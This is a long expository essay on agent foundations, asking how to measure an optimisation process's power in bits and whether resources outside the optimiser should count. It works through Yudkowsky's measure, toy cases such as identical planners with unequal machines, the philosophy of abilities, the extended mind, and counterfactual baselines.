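# Measuring the power of an optimisation process: do outside resources count?

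## The measure in bits and the choice of boundary

Agent foundations is the branch of theory that asks what an agent is and how to describe one mathematically. In this field, an optimisation process is anything that reliably moves the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering. A chess program is an optimisation process because it steers games towards positions in which it has won. A person who builds a working car from a heap of parts is one too. An optimisation process doesn't have to think, so natural selection also counts, because it produces organisms that are good at copying themselves. Chance would almost never produce results like these, and researchers usually measure optimisation power by calculating how rarely chance would produce them.

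Resources such as energy, time, computation, tools, knowledge and a strong position complicate the measure in bits. A chess program on a fast computer wins games that the same program loses on a slow one. Whether the fast computer should raise the program's score depends on where we draw the boundary between the optimiser and its surroundings, and for most systems more than one boundary is defensible.

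### Outcomes, orderings and baselines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed the best-known measure in two 2008 blog posts, first in *Optimization* and then more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10^29 atoms. Nearly every other arrangement of those atoms is not a vehicle. Randomly rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would almost always leave the car without working air conditioning. The Corolla is not the best possible car, but it belongs to a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could have formed. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky points out that "improbable" here means improbable under random selection, since working cars are quite likely once engineers exist.

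The measure needs three inputs. The first is an outcome space, the set of ways things could turn out, described in whatever detail matters. For chess, that might be every possible final position, or just win, draw and loss.

Another is a preference ordering, a ranking of those outcomes from worse to better. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an online introduction to the idea, requires one of any two different states to rank above the other. It also requires the comparisons to be transitive, so that if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. Yudkowsky's measure also allows ties, so that all wins at chess can share a rank. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and a population can repeat this cycle indefinitely. Yudkowsky doesn't count this cycling as optimisation, because no transitive ordering ranks every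 variant above the one it displaces.

An ordering ranks a gold medal above a silver without recording how much better it is. A utility function records this by assigning numbers to outcomes, though only ratios of differences between the numbers are meaningful, since doubling every number or adding ten to each leaves the same choices best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that restates and tests the 2008 proposal, gives a case where the sizes of the differences seem to matter. Achieving the second best of three outcomes looks like more of an achievement if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but a measure built on the ordering alone can't distinguish the two cases. One reader replied that optimisation only ever needed the ordering. On this reader's view, utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles,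 whereas natural selection never has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The reply has some force, but the number then measures only how rare a result is, without measuring how much it is worth.

The last thing the measure needs is a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser were absent or inactive. It is hard to say what "absent" should mean for something already embedded in the world. The achieved distribution gives the probabilities with the optimiser at work. For a finite set of outcomes, Yudkowsky allows simple counting, which treats them all as equally likely. More generally, he asks for a measure of how probable outcomes are without optimisation.

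### The score

Take the outcome the process achieved and call it x. Add up the baseline probability of x and of every outcome that ranks at least as high. The smaller the total, the more impressive the result, and the optimisation power is the negative base-two logarithm of that total:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. Each additional bit means the baseline chance of doing at least that well is half as large. At twenty bits, a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

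Stuart Armstrong gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, ranked from worst to best. If a system brings about X4, four of the eight outcomes (X4 to X7) are at least as good, so the baseline chance of doing that well is one half and the system scores 1 bit. For X6, only two outcomes are at least as good, so the chance is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. X7, the best outcome, has a chance of one eighth and scores 3 bits. X0 scores 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good.

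The measure depends heavily on the baseline. If we add eight outcomes worse than X0 to the list and keep all outcomes equally likely, X6 rises from 2 bits to 3 without any change in what the system does. This is because two outcomes in sixteen are now at least as good as X6, instead of two in eight.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends the score from outcomes to actions by defining an action's power as its expected score, averaged over the outcomes it might lead to according to their probabilities. If a fair draw picks one of the eight outcomes by pure chance, the expected score is still about 1.1 bits, because the draw sometimes lands on X6 or X7 and no outcome scores below zero. A low average score is therefore not evidence that anything is optimising.

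A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post raised a related objection. Yudkowsky had presented the score as a measure of how unexpected the outcome would be if there were no optimiser, so that a high score is strong evidence for one. The commenter objected that an improbable outcome can also be evidence against an optimiser. If we knew in advance that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would count against the presence of one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, because detecting an optimiser requires comparing how probable the outcome is with it and without it, and the formula includes only the probability without it. The score still works as a measure of how far a known optimiser has pushed things.

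Biologists arrived at the same formula in a different way. Jack Szostak and coworkers introduced a quantity called functional information. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) makes this quantity central to a proposed law of nature about evolving systems. One chooses a function, such as speeding up a particular chemical reaction, and a degree to which a molecule performs it. Functional information is the negative base-two logarithm of the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least that well. For example, a strand of RNA ten units long has four options for each unit, so there are 4^10, or roughly a million, possible sequences. If exactly one sequence performs the function best, it has 20 bits of functional information, and the worst sequence has none.

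Wong and colleagues stress that the number is defined only relative to a chosen function. An enzyme that scores well for one reaction scores at or near zero for most others. They also want the calculation to include the environment, and they argue that the measure is still not subjective, since both the function and the environment can be stated objectively. They concede that nobody can compute it for most complex systems, because that would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs. Yudkowsky says much the same of optimisation power outside small formal problems. In both fields the formula serves mainly as a standard for thinking about harder cases, so it is all the more important to be clear about what it applies to.

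### One planner and two machines

It is not clear whether outside resources count, and a toy case invented for this report shows why.

Suppose there are twelve switches in a row and, if nobody touches them, each is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others. Outcomes are ranked by how many switches are on, counting from the left, before the first one that is off. A row that begins on, on, off counts as two, whatever comes after. An untouched row has a 1 in 2 chance of a count of at least one, a 1 in 4 chance of at least two, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of all twelve.

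A planner sends a machine a single command, either "on" or "off". This planner, which can be a very simple program, always sends "on". In one room, the machine responds by setting all twelve switches. In the next room, an identical planner sends the same command to a weaker machine, which sets only the leftmost switch and leaves the other eleven to chance.

Suppose first that the planner and machine together count as the optimiser. The baseline is then a row of random switches. The strong machine guarantees a count of twelve, which random switches would reach once in 4,096 tries, so the score is 12 bits. The weak machine guarantees a count of at least one, which random switches would reach half the time, so the score is 1 bit.

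If the planner alone counts as the optimiser, the machine is part of the environment. The baseline then keeps the machine and replaces only the planner, with a coin toss that sends "on" or "off" at random. In the first room, the coin turns on all twelve switches half the time. The baseline probability of a full row rises from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 2, so the planner scores 1 bit. In the second room, the coin turns on the leftmost switch half the time, so the identical planner there also scores 1 bit. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes this kind of comparison in general terms, with agents measured by how much better or worse they do than a fixed reference agent, which may be one that does nothing.

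The first room has therefore lost eleven bits, although nothing in it has changed. With a thousand switches, it would have lost 999 bits.

Both calculations count only the guaranteed result, which excludes luck. In the second room, the eleven untouched switches sometimes happen to extend the run, and averaging over those cases would give the weak machine's room almost 2 bits under either boundary. With the planner alone as the optimiser, the planner with the worse equipment would then score higher, almost 2 bits to 1, because of switches that nothing in the room controls.

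One can also draw the boundary around the machine instead of the planner. The planner still sends "on", but random settings replace whatever the machine would have done. The strong machine now scores 12 bits and the weak one 1 bit. In the first room, the planner alone therefore scores 1 bit, the machine alone 12, and the pair 12. The separate scores add up to 13 bits, more than the pair's 12, because the full row depends on both parts and each calculation attributes the joint result to one of them.

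### Three questions

Real systems are more complicated than a row of switches, and the same difficulty raises three questions about them: where the optimiser is, what it should get credit for, and whether one number can be used for every boundary.

In the toy case, the planner was labelled in advance, and much of the formal work on measuring intelligence has relied on similar labels. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that earlier definitions treated agent and environment as separate entities, with the agent's computation happening outside the environment. This is convenient for proving theorems, but no physical agent is separate in this way. Yudkowsky, answering a reader, pointed out that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just one crew of people. This was one reason he wrote of optimisation processes rather than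 just optimisers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can be part of how the person acts and observes, or another object in the surroundings. The same ambiguity arises in software. Abel and colleagues cite Nan Jiang's case of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. One can draw the boundary around the entire network and the program's source of random numbers, or around only the last few layers.

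Even if we identified the optimiser, we would still have to decide what to credit it with. Yudkowsky's post gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. Its programmers did a single piece of work, but the program has to search afresh in every game, so a hundred wins might count as one feat of design or as a hundred feats of search. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion thread about the 2008 measure, one participant defended the score by attaching it to "agent+code+hardware+power available", and granted that it breaks down for an algorithm considered apart from any of these. Always drawing the boundary this widely is consistent, but it rates two identical planners at 12 bits and 1 bit. For measuring intelligence rather than raw power, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the score by the resources used.

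The remaining question is whether a single number can be correct. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a frame of reference that includes a boundary. Following Jiang, they note that moving the boundary changes quantities central to the theory of learning agents, such as the optimal policy, the best available rule for choosing actions. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have not proved it formally. They also raise the most natural objection to the claim about boundaries, which is that drawing a different line picks out a different agent. On that reading, the 12 bits and the 1 bit do not conflict, because the first figure is for a planner with a machine and the second is for the planner alone.

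The doubt is reasonable, and it resolves the apparent paradox. But it does not settle which of the two figures to use as the measure of the planner's power. It also leaves open whether one boundary is better justified than the others, or whether some formula, unlike Yudkowsky's, could give the same answer for all of them.

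## Thought experiments about equal minds with unequal means

Much of the argument about outside resources has relied on short thought experiments. The most useful ones keep the mind the same and change only its resources, but the best-known examples do this less cleanly.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong wrote that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Likewise, a naive search algorithm running across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of the 1940s. In each pair, the better mind or program has the worse means. The examples show that means can outweigh ability, but not by how much. We could find out for the programs by running both on one machine. It is less clear how to equalise the means of the king and the peasant. If the peasant took the throne, he would gain advisers, tutors and a treasury, and after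 a few years with them he might not have the same mind.

### Power here and power elsewhere

Armstrong saw nothing wrong with ranking the king higher than the peasant. Yudkowsky's formula starts from the outcome a system actually brought about. Armstrong thought this was right because the aim is to measure how powerful a system is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. If the king orders a foolish canal, workers dig it, but nobody digs the better canal the peasant has in mind. The king's decisions are therefore more useful for predicting what will happen to the countryside.

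Armstrong was less comfortable with a case that does hold the mind fixed. One system wants to compose a brilliant sonnet, and an exact copy of it wants to do so while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The copy scores lower because it is less able to get what it most wants, yet Armstrong thought it was plausibly the more dangerous of the two. He concluded that the score is a very imperfect measure of power. One reader was puzzled by this, since a sonnet in Andromeda is a far smaller target and hitting it should earn more bits. Both points are correct, because a system would score very highly if it reached Andromeda but badly if it wanted to go there and couldn't.

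Another reader in the same thread rejected Armstrong's starting point. This reader wanted a concept that leaves out the properties of the surroundings, and so preferred to measure what a system could achieve rather than what it did achieve. The reader granted that the dangerous optimisers are the ones with actual power, but thought it would be clearer to treat optimisation power as a trait of the optimiser, and to add that the trait is dangerous in an environment that suits it. A third participant suggested calculating this by choosing a set of starting situations and scoring the worst or the average result across them. This would also avoid giving a lottery winner credit for a bad bet that happened to pay off.

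Armstrong and his critics want the measure for different purposes, so neither version is a mistaken attempt at the other. Armstrong's version helps predict a system's effects, and his critics' version helps predict what would happen if the system moved.

*the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a modern counterpart to the king. It attributes Donald Trump's power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, rather than to the quality of his brain "considered in isolation". Such authority is hard to classify as either the president's own or an outside resource, because he can use it but it consists largely of other people's readiness to cooperate.

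*Three Notions of "Power"* gives a historical example of a farmer who did better than a king. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, despite his great wealth and authority. That same year, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a much milder disease that protects against smallpox. If we rank outcomes by how well a household withstands smallpox, the farmer outranks the king. Actual power therefore depends on the preference ordering as well as on the means. Jesty's advantage came from knowing that milkmaids who had caught cowpox seemed not to catch smallpox, not from a larger estate or a stronger army.

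### The password and the powerless machine

Knowledge causes trouble for everyone in this dispute, as a reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post showed with a thought experiment. The village idiot learns the password to an enormous, abandoned online bank account. He now has vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, although nobody would call him more intelligent. His reasoning has not improved, and he has gained no status or physical strength. But he can now think of logging in with that password, which would not occur to Einstein.

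Suppose the password is ten random letters and the bank allows one attempt. Typing ten letters at random would open the account about once in 141 trillion tries, so the idiot's successful login is worth about 47 bits. Einstein has to guess, so his expected score is close to zero.

Someone who sides with Armstrong can accept the ranking, as in the king's case. They could explain the king's ranking by separating his mind from his position, but that explanation doesn't work for the idiot, because the only thing that changed was inside his head. Leaving out the surroundings doesn't solve the problem either. If the boundary is the skull, the password is inside it and the idiot keeps his 47 bits. To take the bits away, one must exclude what he knows, and the same rule would exclude what Einstein knew about physics and what Jesty knew about cowpox.

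The password gives access to money, which helps with nearly everything, so being useful for many problems doesn't clearly distinguish physics from the password. A more promising difference is that the password would be worthless if the bank closed the account, whereas physics would still be true. This is a matter of degree, though, since Jesty's knowledge would also have been of little use to him in a country without cows.

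The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence. For example, you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one yourself. If so, the idiot's later purchases draw on the optimisation of many other people. This explains where the bits come from, but not whether to credit them to him. It also doesn't explain the login itself, which needed no engineers' help.

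A different reader of the post imagined the reverse: a vastly intelligent AI with no means of acting. It runs on a disk with a power source and all kinds of sensors, but has no internet connection, no robot arm and no contact with people. Since events outside the disk go the same way whether or not it is running, the formula gives it the same score as an empty box. The reader concluded that if we define intelligence as steering the world, we will have to deny that this machine is intelligent, and that we should therefore account separately for the power to carry out one's will. A paralysed person or a prisoner raises the same difficulty in a milder form.

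The objection is strong against anyone who treats the score as a measure of intelligence, but much weaker against Armstrong, who can agree that the machine has no power and add that this is good news. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain.

### Tacos, buttons and bottles

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a cleaner case, in which only the surroundings differ. Getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, even for the same person who likes tacos just as much in both places. The commenter found it odd that a person's optimisation power could depend largely on where they were.

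Generous surroundings make success more common but also make each success worth fewer bits, so whether they raise or lower the average score depends on the numbers. Suppose that someone wandering at random would end the day with a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in 1,024 in the desert. A taco is then worth 2 bits in Berkeley and 10 in the desert. But our taco lover succeeds every day in Berkeley and perhaps one day in a hundred in the desert, and a day without a taco scores zero, so she averages 2 bits in Berkeley and 0.1 in the desert. If we ignored local conditions and counted "taco" and "no taco" as equally likely everywhere, a taco would be worth 1 bit in either place, however hard it was to get.

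The same commenter imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best world you can conceive of and one that produces a taco. Pressing either button takes the same effort, but the scores are enormously far apart. The same was true of the two identical planners with unequal machines. The commenter objected that the score depends only on which outcome occurred, not on how the agent got there. The commenter thought that picking up a water bottle next to you should take less optimisation than constructing one out of a featureless soup of matter, even though you end up holding the same bottle.

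Preferences can produce the effect even when the surroundings stay the same. The commenter hesitated to call someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home a powerful optimiser, even though that person already lives in the world they rank highest. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a system with few preferences might be extremely effective if it had more of them.

One participant answered that a whole system does the optimising, so the theory need not start by dividing the agent from its environment. When only one part of the system is responsible, the participant said, we can separate that part out and ask what it would do in other environments. Philosophers have asked this question about people for decades.

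### General and specific ability

*Abilities* (2010), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2025, uses the example of a trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve. An equally well-trained player miles from any court, without a racket or ball, lacks the specific ability but has the general one. The entry credits the distinction to Honoré (1964) and Mele (2003). We need both notions because with only the specific one, we couldn't distinguish the second player from someone who never learned tennis.

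Abilities resemble dispositions in that a system can keep them when it has no opportunity to show them. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase that stays fragile while it is packed in bubble wrap. Armstrong's critics wanted optimisation power to be like fragility, but Armstrong was measuring something closer to whether the vase will break in its current circumstances.

The disconnected AI looks like the stranded tennis player, but we attribute a general ability to the player because she trained for it and has served many times before. A machine that has never acted has no such record, so we can only stipulate that it is brilliant. In practice, we would have to connect it to something to find out whether it is.

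Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities (2013) fits the problem of boundaries better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a narrow ability depends only on an agent's internal constitution, so two perfect duplicates governed by the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. The two identical planners therefore have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones.

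The same distinction applies to the password case. A duplicate of the village idiot, in a town where the bank has closed the account, would remember the same ten letters but get nothing for typing them. So typing the letters is a narrow ability, while getting the money is a wide one. This doesn't put Einstein back ahead of the idiot, though. The idiot has gained a narrow ability that Einstein lacks, so "narrow" can't simply mean "intelligent".

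A retired ski instructor who can no longer physically get down a slope still seems to know how to ski, and he can still teach it. Some philosophers who hold that knowing how implies being able answer that he can still ski in a sense, because he would succeed in some relevant set of circumstances, even if those circumstances never occur. Their answer depends heavily on which circumstances are relevant.

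Philosophers also disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, general ability is more basic, and a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. If that is correct, we could hope to measure general ability by itself and account for opportunity afterwards. On another view, which Maier suggested in 2015, specific ability is more basic, and having a general ability means having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. This closely resembles the proposal in Armstrong's comment thread to score a system over a set of starting situations. On Maier's view, general power is measurable in principle, but only after someone has chosen the range of circumstances.

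That choice matters because general abilities vary in breadth. Kittle (2015) calls an ability global if the agent can exercise it in many kinds of circumstances and local if only in a few. Suppose a tennis player can serve only in light wind, on a well-kept court and without distractions. Her ability is general, since she keeps it when she is away from the court, but it is local. Someone who can find a taco only in Berkeley has a similarly local ability.

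### The extended mind

All of this assumes that we know where the agent stops and its surroundings begin. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption for human thought in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe three people who must decide whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. The first rotates the shape mentally. The second can press a button to make the computer rotate it on the screen. The third has a neural implant that performs the same rotation as fast as the computer does. The second and third cases differ only in whether the computation happens outside or inside the skull.

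The example is partly real, since players of the computer game Tetris can rotate a shape mentally or by pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite calculations by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including the time needed to select it. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often rotate a shape to see whether it fits, not just to put it in place, and in those cases the button helps them think.

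Clark and Chalmers argue that if we count the implant as part of the thinker, we have no good reason to exclude the button. They hold that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. This is known as the parity principle, and Michael Wheeler identifies it as central to Clark's later defence of the extended mind.

Their most famous example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, just as another person, Inga, would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. This claim depends on how Otto uses the notebook. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it has relevant information. He can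 get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

Brie Gertler distinguishes the claim about Otto's beliefs from the claim that a calculator someone always carries and uses may be part of that person's cognitive processing. She finds the claim about beliefs more contentious. The claim about the calculator is enough for measuring optimisation, because we can ask whether a search that runs partly on paper is one process or two without deciding whether a notebook can contain beliefs.

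Clark and Chalmers argue that portability matters only because it makes a resource reliable. They take seriously the objection that real thinking must be portable, so that the true mind is what you can bring to any task and a calculator that comes and goes is an extra. But they reply that a calculator can be as reliable as a brain, which also fails at times through injury, sleep or drink. Judging resources by reliability plausibly makes the taco shops part of the taco lover's environment, because they don't follow her into the desert. It also treats the password the same whether the idiot memorises it or always carries it in a notebook.

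The parity principle doesn't help with the king. His authority is reliable and goes with him throughout his kingdom, but the principle applies only to things we would call thinking if they happened in his head, and what an army does is not one of them. An optimisation process also need not think at all, so we would need a different principle to decide whether armies, money and machines belong to an optimiser.

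Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa deny that reliable connection could ever be such a principle. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", published in Richard Menary's anthology, also titled *The Extended Mind* (2010), they argue that being coupled to a system is not the same as being part of it. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms or cools. The bending is closely coupled to the temperature of the room and to the air conditioner, but nobody thinks the bending extends into the room. To show that a notebook is part of a mind, one would first need to say what makes any process mental, and then show that the notebook meets that standard.

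This is a good objection to any quick argument that the king's army is part of the king because it obeys him, but it doesn't show that the army is not part of him. A defender of the wide boundary can reply that the unit of interest is whatever reliably produces the outcome, mental or not. That reply raises what Joel Parthemore describes as a common worry about cognitive bloat. If a notebook counts as part of a mind, it is hard to exclude libraries and the internet, and an optimiser that includes everything it relies on might take in most of an economy. Parthemore himself thinks that strict boundaries are problematic as concepts, especially the one between mind and world.

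We could also draw the boundary of the mind more narrowly. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that we treat even a person's memory as an external resource, which inner processes search much as they search the environment. That would put the password outside the idiot's mind, along with the money, and so remove his advantage over Einstein. But it would also put everything Einstein had learned outside his mind. Clark and Chalmers suspect that most people would find the remaining mind too small.

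### Two senses of power and no scale

The cases support one firm conclusion, that people use "power" for at least two different things. One is what a system can bring about where it is, with what it has. The other is what it would bring about across a range of situations. The identical planners prove that no single score can measure both, because they differ in the first sense, having different machines, but must be equal in the second, since they are duplicates.

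Intuition fails when we ask how much power a system has in the second sense. Suppose a planner could be in either room, and we score the planner and its machine together, at 12 bits with the strong machine and 1 bit with the weak one. The same planner averages 10.9 bits if it is in the room with the strong machine nine times out of ten, and 2.1 bits if it is there one time in ten. If we go by the worst case, it scores 1 bit.

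Measuring the planner's power also requires specifying its goal. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagined two agents that are identical except that one has an easy task and the other an impossible one. Should a measure rate them equally because they are otherwise the same, or rate the first higher because it succeeds? The participant doubted that any universal scale could settle this, and proposed comparing only agents with the same goals. Another thought the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimisation power. Even after the goal is specified, measuring the planner's general power requires listing the rooms it might be in and deciding how much weight to give each one.

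## Comparing the world with and without the system

To average a planner's power over several rooms, we need a score for each room. Each score compares what happened with a baseline that describes the world without the optimiser. Because the optimiser was present, the baseline has to be a counterfactual, an account of how things would have gone if something had been different.

To see that a refrigerator works, we have to compare the milk inside it with milk left on the counter. Comparing the world before and after may seem safer because both states are real, but it would count the refrigerator as harmful, since the milk is slightly worse at the end of the week than at the start. In *draft the optimization toolbox*, Alex Altair makes the general point that some systems move up or down an ordering by default, so he adds a measure that he calls counterfactual optimisation.

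*What is optimization power, formally?*, a forum discussion, quotes Yudkowsky's description of the baseline as a world with "no optimization processes around". Taken literally, this removes too much. A driver gets to the airport quickly partly because of the car, the roads and the signs, all of which other optimisation processes produced. To measure the driver, we have to remove the driver's contribution and leave the roads in place. This requires first deciding what the driver's contribution includes, so the comparison depends on a boundary we have already drawn.

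### What "without" could mean

In 2012, Altair asked what it means to describe the world without an optimiser. Is the optimiser's matter gone? Is it present but not acting, and if so, what counts as not acting? Or did the optimiser never exist? He thought these questions were easier to answer for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

Altair also saw a dilemma in describing the outcomes. Leaving the optimiser out of the description means treating it as separate from the world, which is false of any physical system. But if the description includes the optimiser, it is hard to say what the same outcome would look like without one.

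Armstrong ran into this dilemma with his eight outcomes, X0 to X7, which he meant to be equally likely if the system did not exist. But each outcome is a final state of the whole world, which includes whether the system exists. Suppose the system always brings about X6. Then a world with the system can only end in X6, and the other seven outcomes are possible only in worlds without it. To say that the system achieved X6 out of eight possibilities, Armstrong had to treat X6 with the system and X6 without it as the same outcome. He concluded that this requires a coarse description of the world that ignores the system itself.

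If the system is a robot that tidies a room, a coarse description might record only whether the room is tidy and ignore the robot itself. It is less clear whether the description should also ignore the drained battery, the wheel marks on the carpet and the electricity bill. If it includes the electricity, a tidy room with the robot no longer matches a tidy room without it. If it ignores the electricity, the measurement leaves out the energy the robot used. The choice of which details to ignore therefore partly decides whether outside resources count, before anyone calculates a score.

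### Taking the robot out of the room

The simplest baseline is the world without the system. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, its co-author Matt MacDermott gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The room can be tidy or untidy, and he puts the probability that it would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. The robot tidies it, so it scores 11 bits.

MacDermott suggested that anyone uneasy about imaginary worlds could treat the comparison as a controlled experiment. They would put the robot in the messy room and record what happens, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without the robot. The baseline can be observed in this case, but not in the case of natural selection, because nobody can rerun the history of life without it.

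The experiment is difficult even for the robot, because estimating a probability of 1/2048 would take many thousands of trials. If the rooms were exactly alike and nothing happened by chance, the empty room would stay untidy every time, so the baseline probability would be zero and the robot's score infinite. A finite score requires some variation between trials, such as an occasional visitor who tidies up, and the experimenter has to decide how much variation to allow.

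Measuring by removal also gives the robot credit for everything that is removed with it. Suppose a second robot runs the same software on a failing motor and tidies the room only one day in eight. It scores 11 bits on those days and zero on the rest, an average of about 1.4 bits. The software is equally good in both robots, but removing a robot takes away its software and motor together, so the comparison can't separate their contributions.

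The time of removal matters too. If we carry the robot out this morning, the room will almost certainly stay untidy. If the household had never owned a robot, someone might have tidied up every other day, and the same tidy room would score only 1 bit. Altair distinguishes between an optimiser that is gone and one that never existed, and choosing one over the other can change the score by 10 bits.

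### Replacing the output with noise

A reader answered Altair with a different baseline, which leaves the optimiser in place and replaces its output with random noise. Suppose an AI in a sealed box can affect the rest of the universe only through a network connection carrying a billion bits per second. In one second, it could send any of 2^1,000,000,000 signals. The reader gave every signal the same probability and used the resulting spread of futures as the baseline. For a human brain, one could do the same with the possible patterns of nerve impulses down the spinal cord.

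This proposal defines chance more precisely. Armstrong had asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what exactly a random try is. Under output randomisation, a random try is one random signal sent through a particular channel.

The reader wanted to separate optimisation power from physical power. A paralysed person can't raise an arm, but random nerve impulses from the same brain wouldn't raise it either, so paralysis doesn't lower the person's score in the comparison. The reader also thought that being in a prison cell doesn't make a man less intelligent. Suppose a paralysed person enters a ten-letter password with an eye tracker and a typist enters it by hand. If random signals would produce random letters in both cases, each of them scores about 47 bits.

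The separation is incomplete, however. A prisoner who can call out chess moves through the bars can still do much better than random moves would, but in a bare cell where nothing he does makes any difference, random signals do just as well and he scores zero.

Luck aside, a system also can't score more bits than it can send through its channel, because random noise always has some chance of sending the same signal. The planner that could send only "on" or "off" could not have scored more than 1 bit. Giving the AI a second network connection would double its maximum score without making it smarter.

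The reader's own formula used a utility function instead of a count of bits. It took the expected utility of what the agent actually did and subtracted the average over everything it could have done. That difference doubles if we double all the utilities, which shouldn't change anything. Another reader fixed this by dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the options differ:

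score = (expected utility of the chosen option − average over all options) / standard deviation over all options

Both identical planners score 1 on this formula because, with only two options, the better one is always one standard deviation above the average, however strong the machine is. The formula also removes the odd advantage that the planner with the weaker machine got from luck. It does what the reader wanted in this case, but it still depends on a list of options.

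### Objections to random output

Altair had considered random output and didn't think it was the right baseline, partly because many optimisers, such as forest fires, natural selection and car factories, have no clear output channel. The reader asked how anyone could define an optimisation process without defining its output. If natural selection produces organisms, we can compare an organism's ability to reproduce with that of a random clump of matter. If it produces genomes, we can compare a genome with a random strand of DNA. The reader later suggested a more practical comparison, between the mutations that became fixed in a population and a random subset of all the mutations that occurred in it.

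These baselines are all reasonable, but they can give very different numbers. If ten mutations occurred, and only one of the 1,024 possible subsets makes the population as fit as it actually is, selection scores 10 bits. If we compare a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases with random DNA, and only one sequence does as well, the score is 2,000 bits. In the first case we treat the existing genome as part of the environment, while in the second we credit selection with building it from nothing.

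The reader couldn't fit forest fires into the model and at first thought this was a good sign, since a concept that covered everything would be too broad. Altair replied that fires reliably turn forests into burnt forests, and that one could measure their success by how much carbon-based material they turn into carbon dioxide. The reader then suggested comparing how fast things oxidise in the fire with the average rate for surfaces in some reference class, and acknowledged that choosing the class is part of defining the optimiser.

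Altair also wanted a reason for giving every output the same weight, since we usually know more about a system than how many outputs it has. The reader answered that deciding involves treating all of one's options as open, even though one will choose only one. This supports weighting the options equally, but it leaves open how to count them. If the planner's machine also accepted the word "go" as a command to turn the switches on, a random choice among three words would succeed two times in three, and the planner's score would fall from 1 bit to about 0.6.

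Altair's other objection was that random output can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no abilities sits still. More powerful equipment does more damage. The reader replied that most random output is harmless, and that a random program with a text terminal would mostly print gibberish. Random output is dangerous only when someone has connected it to something designed to have large effects, such as a bulldozer, and we should expect bad results when a stupid process controls one.

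That is a fair description of what would happen, but it still doesn't separate skill from strength, because doing nothing scores highly when powerful equipment is in a fragile place. Suppose a bulldozer is parked among houses, and 1,023 of every 1,024 random control settings would damage something. A driver who leaves the engine off scores 10 bits for avoiding damage. In an empty field, where no setting would damage anything, the same driver scores zero for leaving it off.

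### An injury in the nerve or in the brain

Another reader liked output randomisation but noticed a drawback. If someone is paralysed by brain damage rather than nerve or muscle damage, random nerve impulses would move the arm even though the person can't. The score therefore depends on where the injury is.

Suppose a person can light one lamp by moving their eyes and another by moving an arm. For each lamp, the brain sends one of four signals, and only one of the four works. The more lamps are lit, the better.

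A healthy person lights both lamps. Random signals would do this one time in 16, so the score is 4 bits. If the nerve to the arm is cut, the person lights only the eye lamp. Random signals can't light the arm lamp either, and they light the eye lamp one time in four, so the score is 2 bits. If the nerve is intact but a brain injury stops the person from ever sending the right arm signal, the person still lights only the eye lamp. But random signals could now light either lamp, and would light at least one of them 7 times in 16. The score is therefore about 1.2 bits, although the visible result is the same as with the cut nerve.

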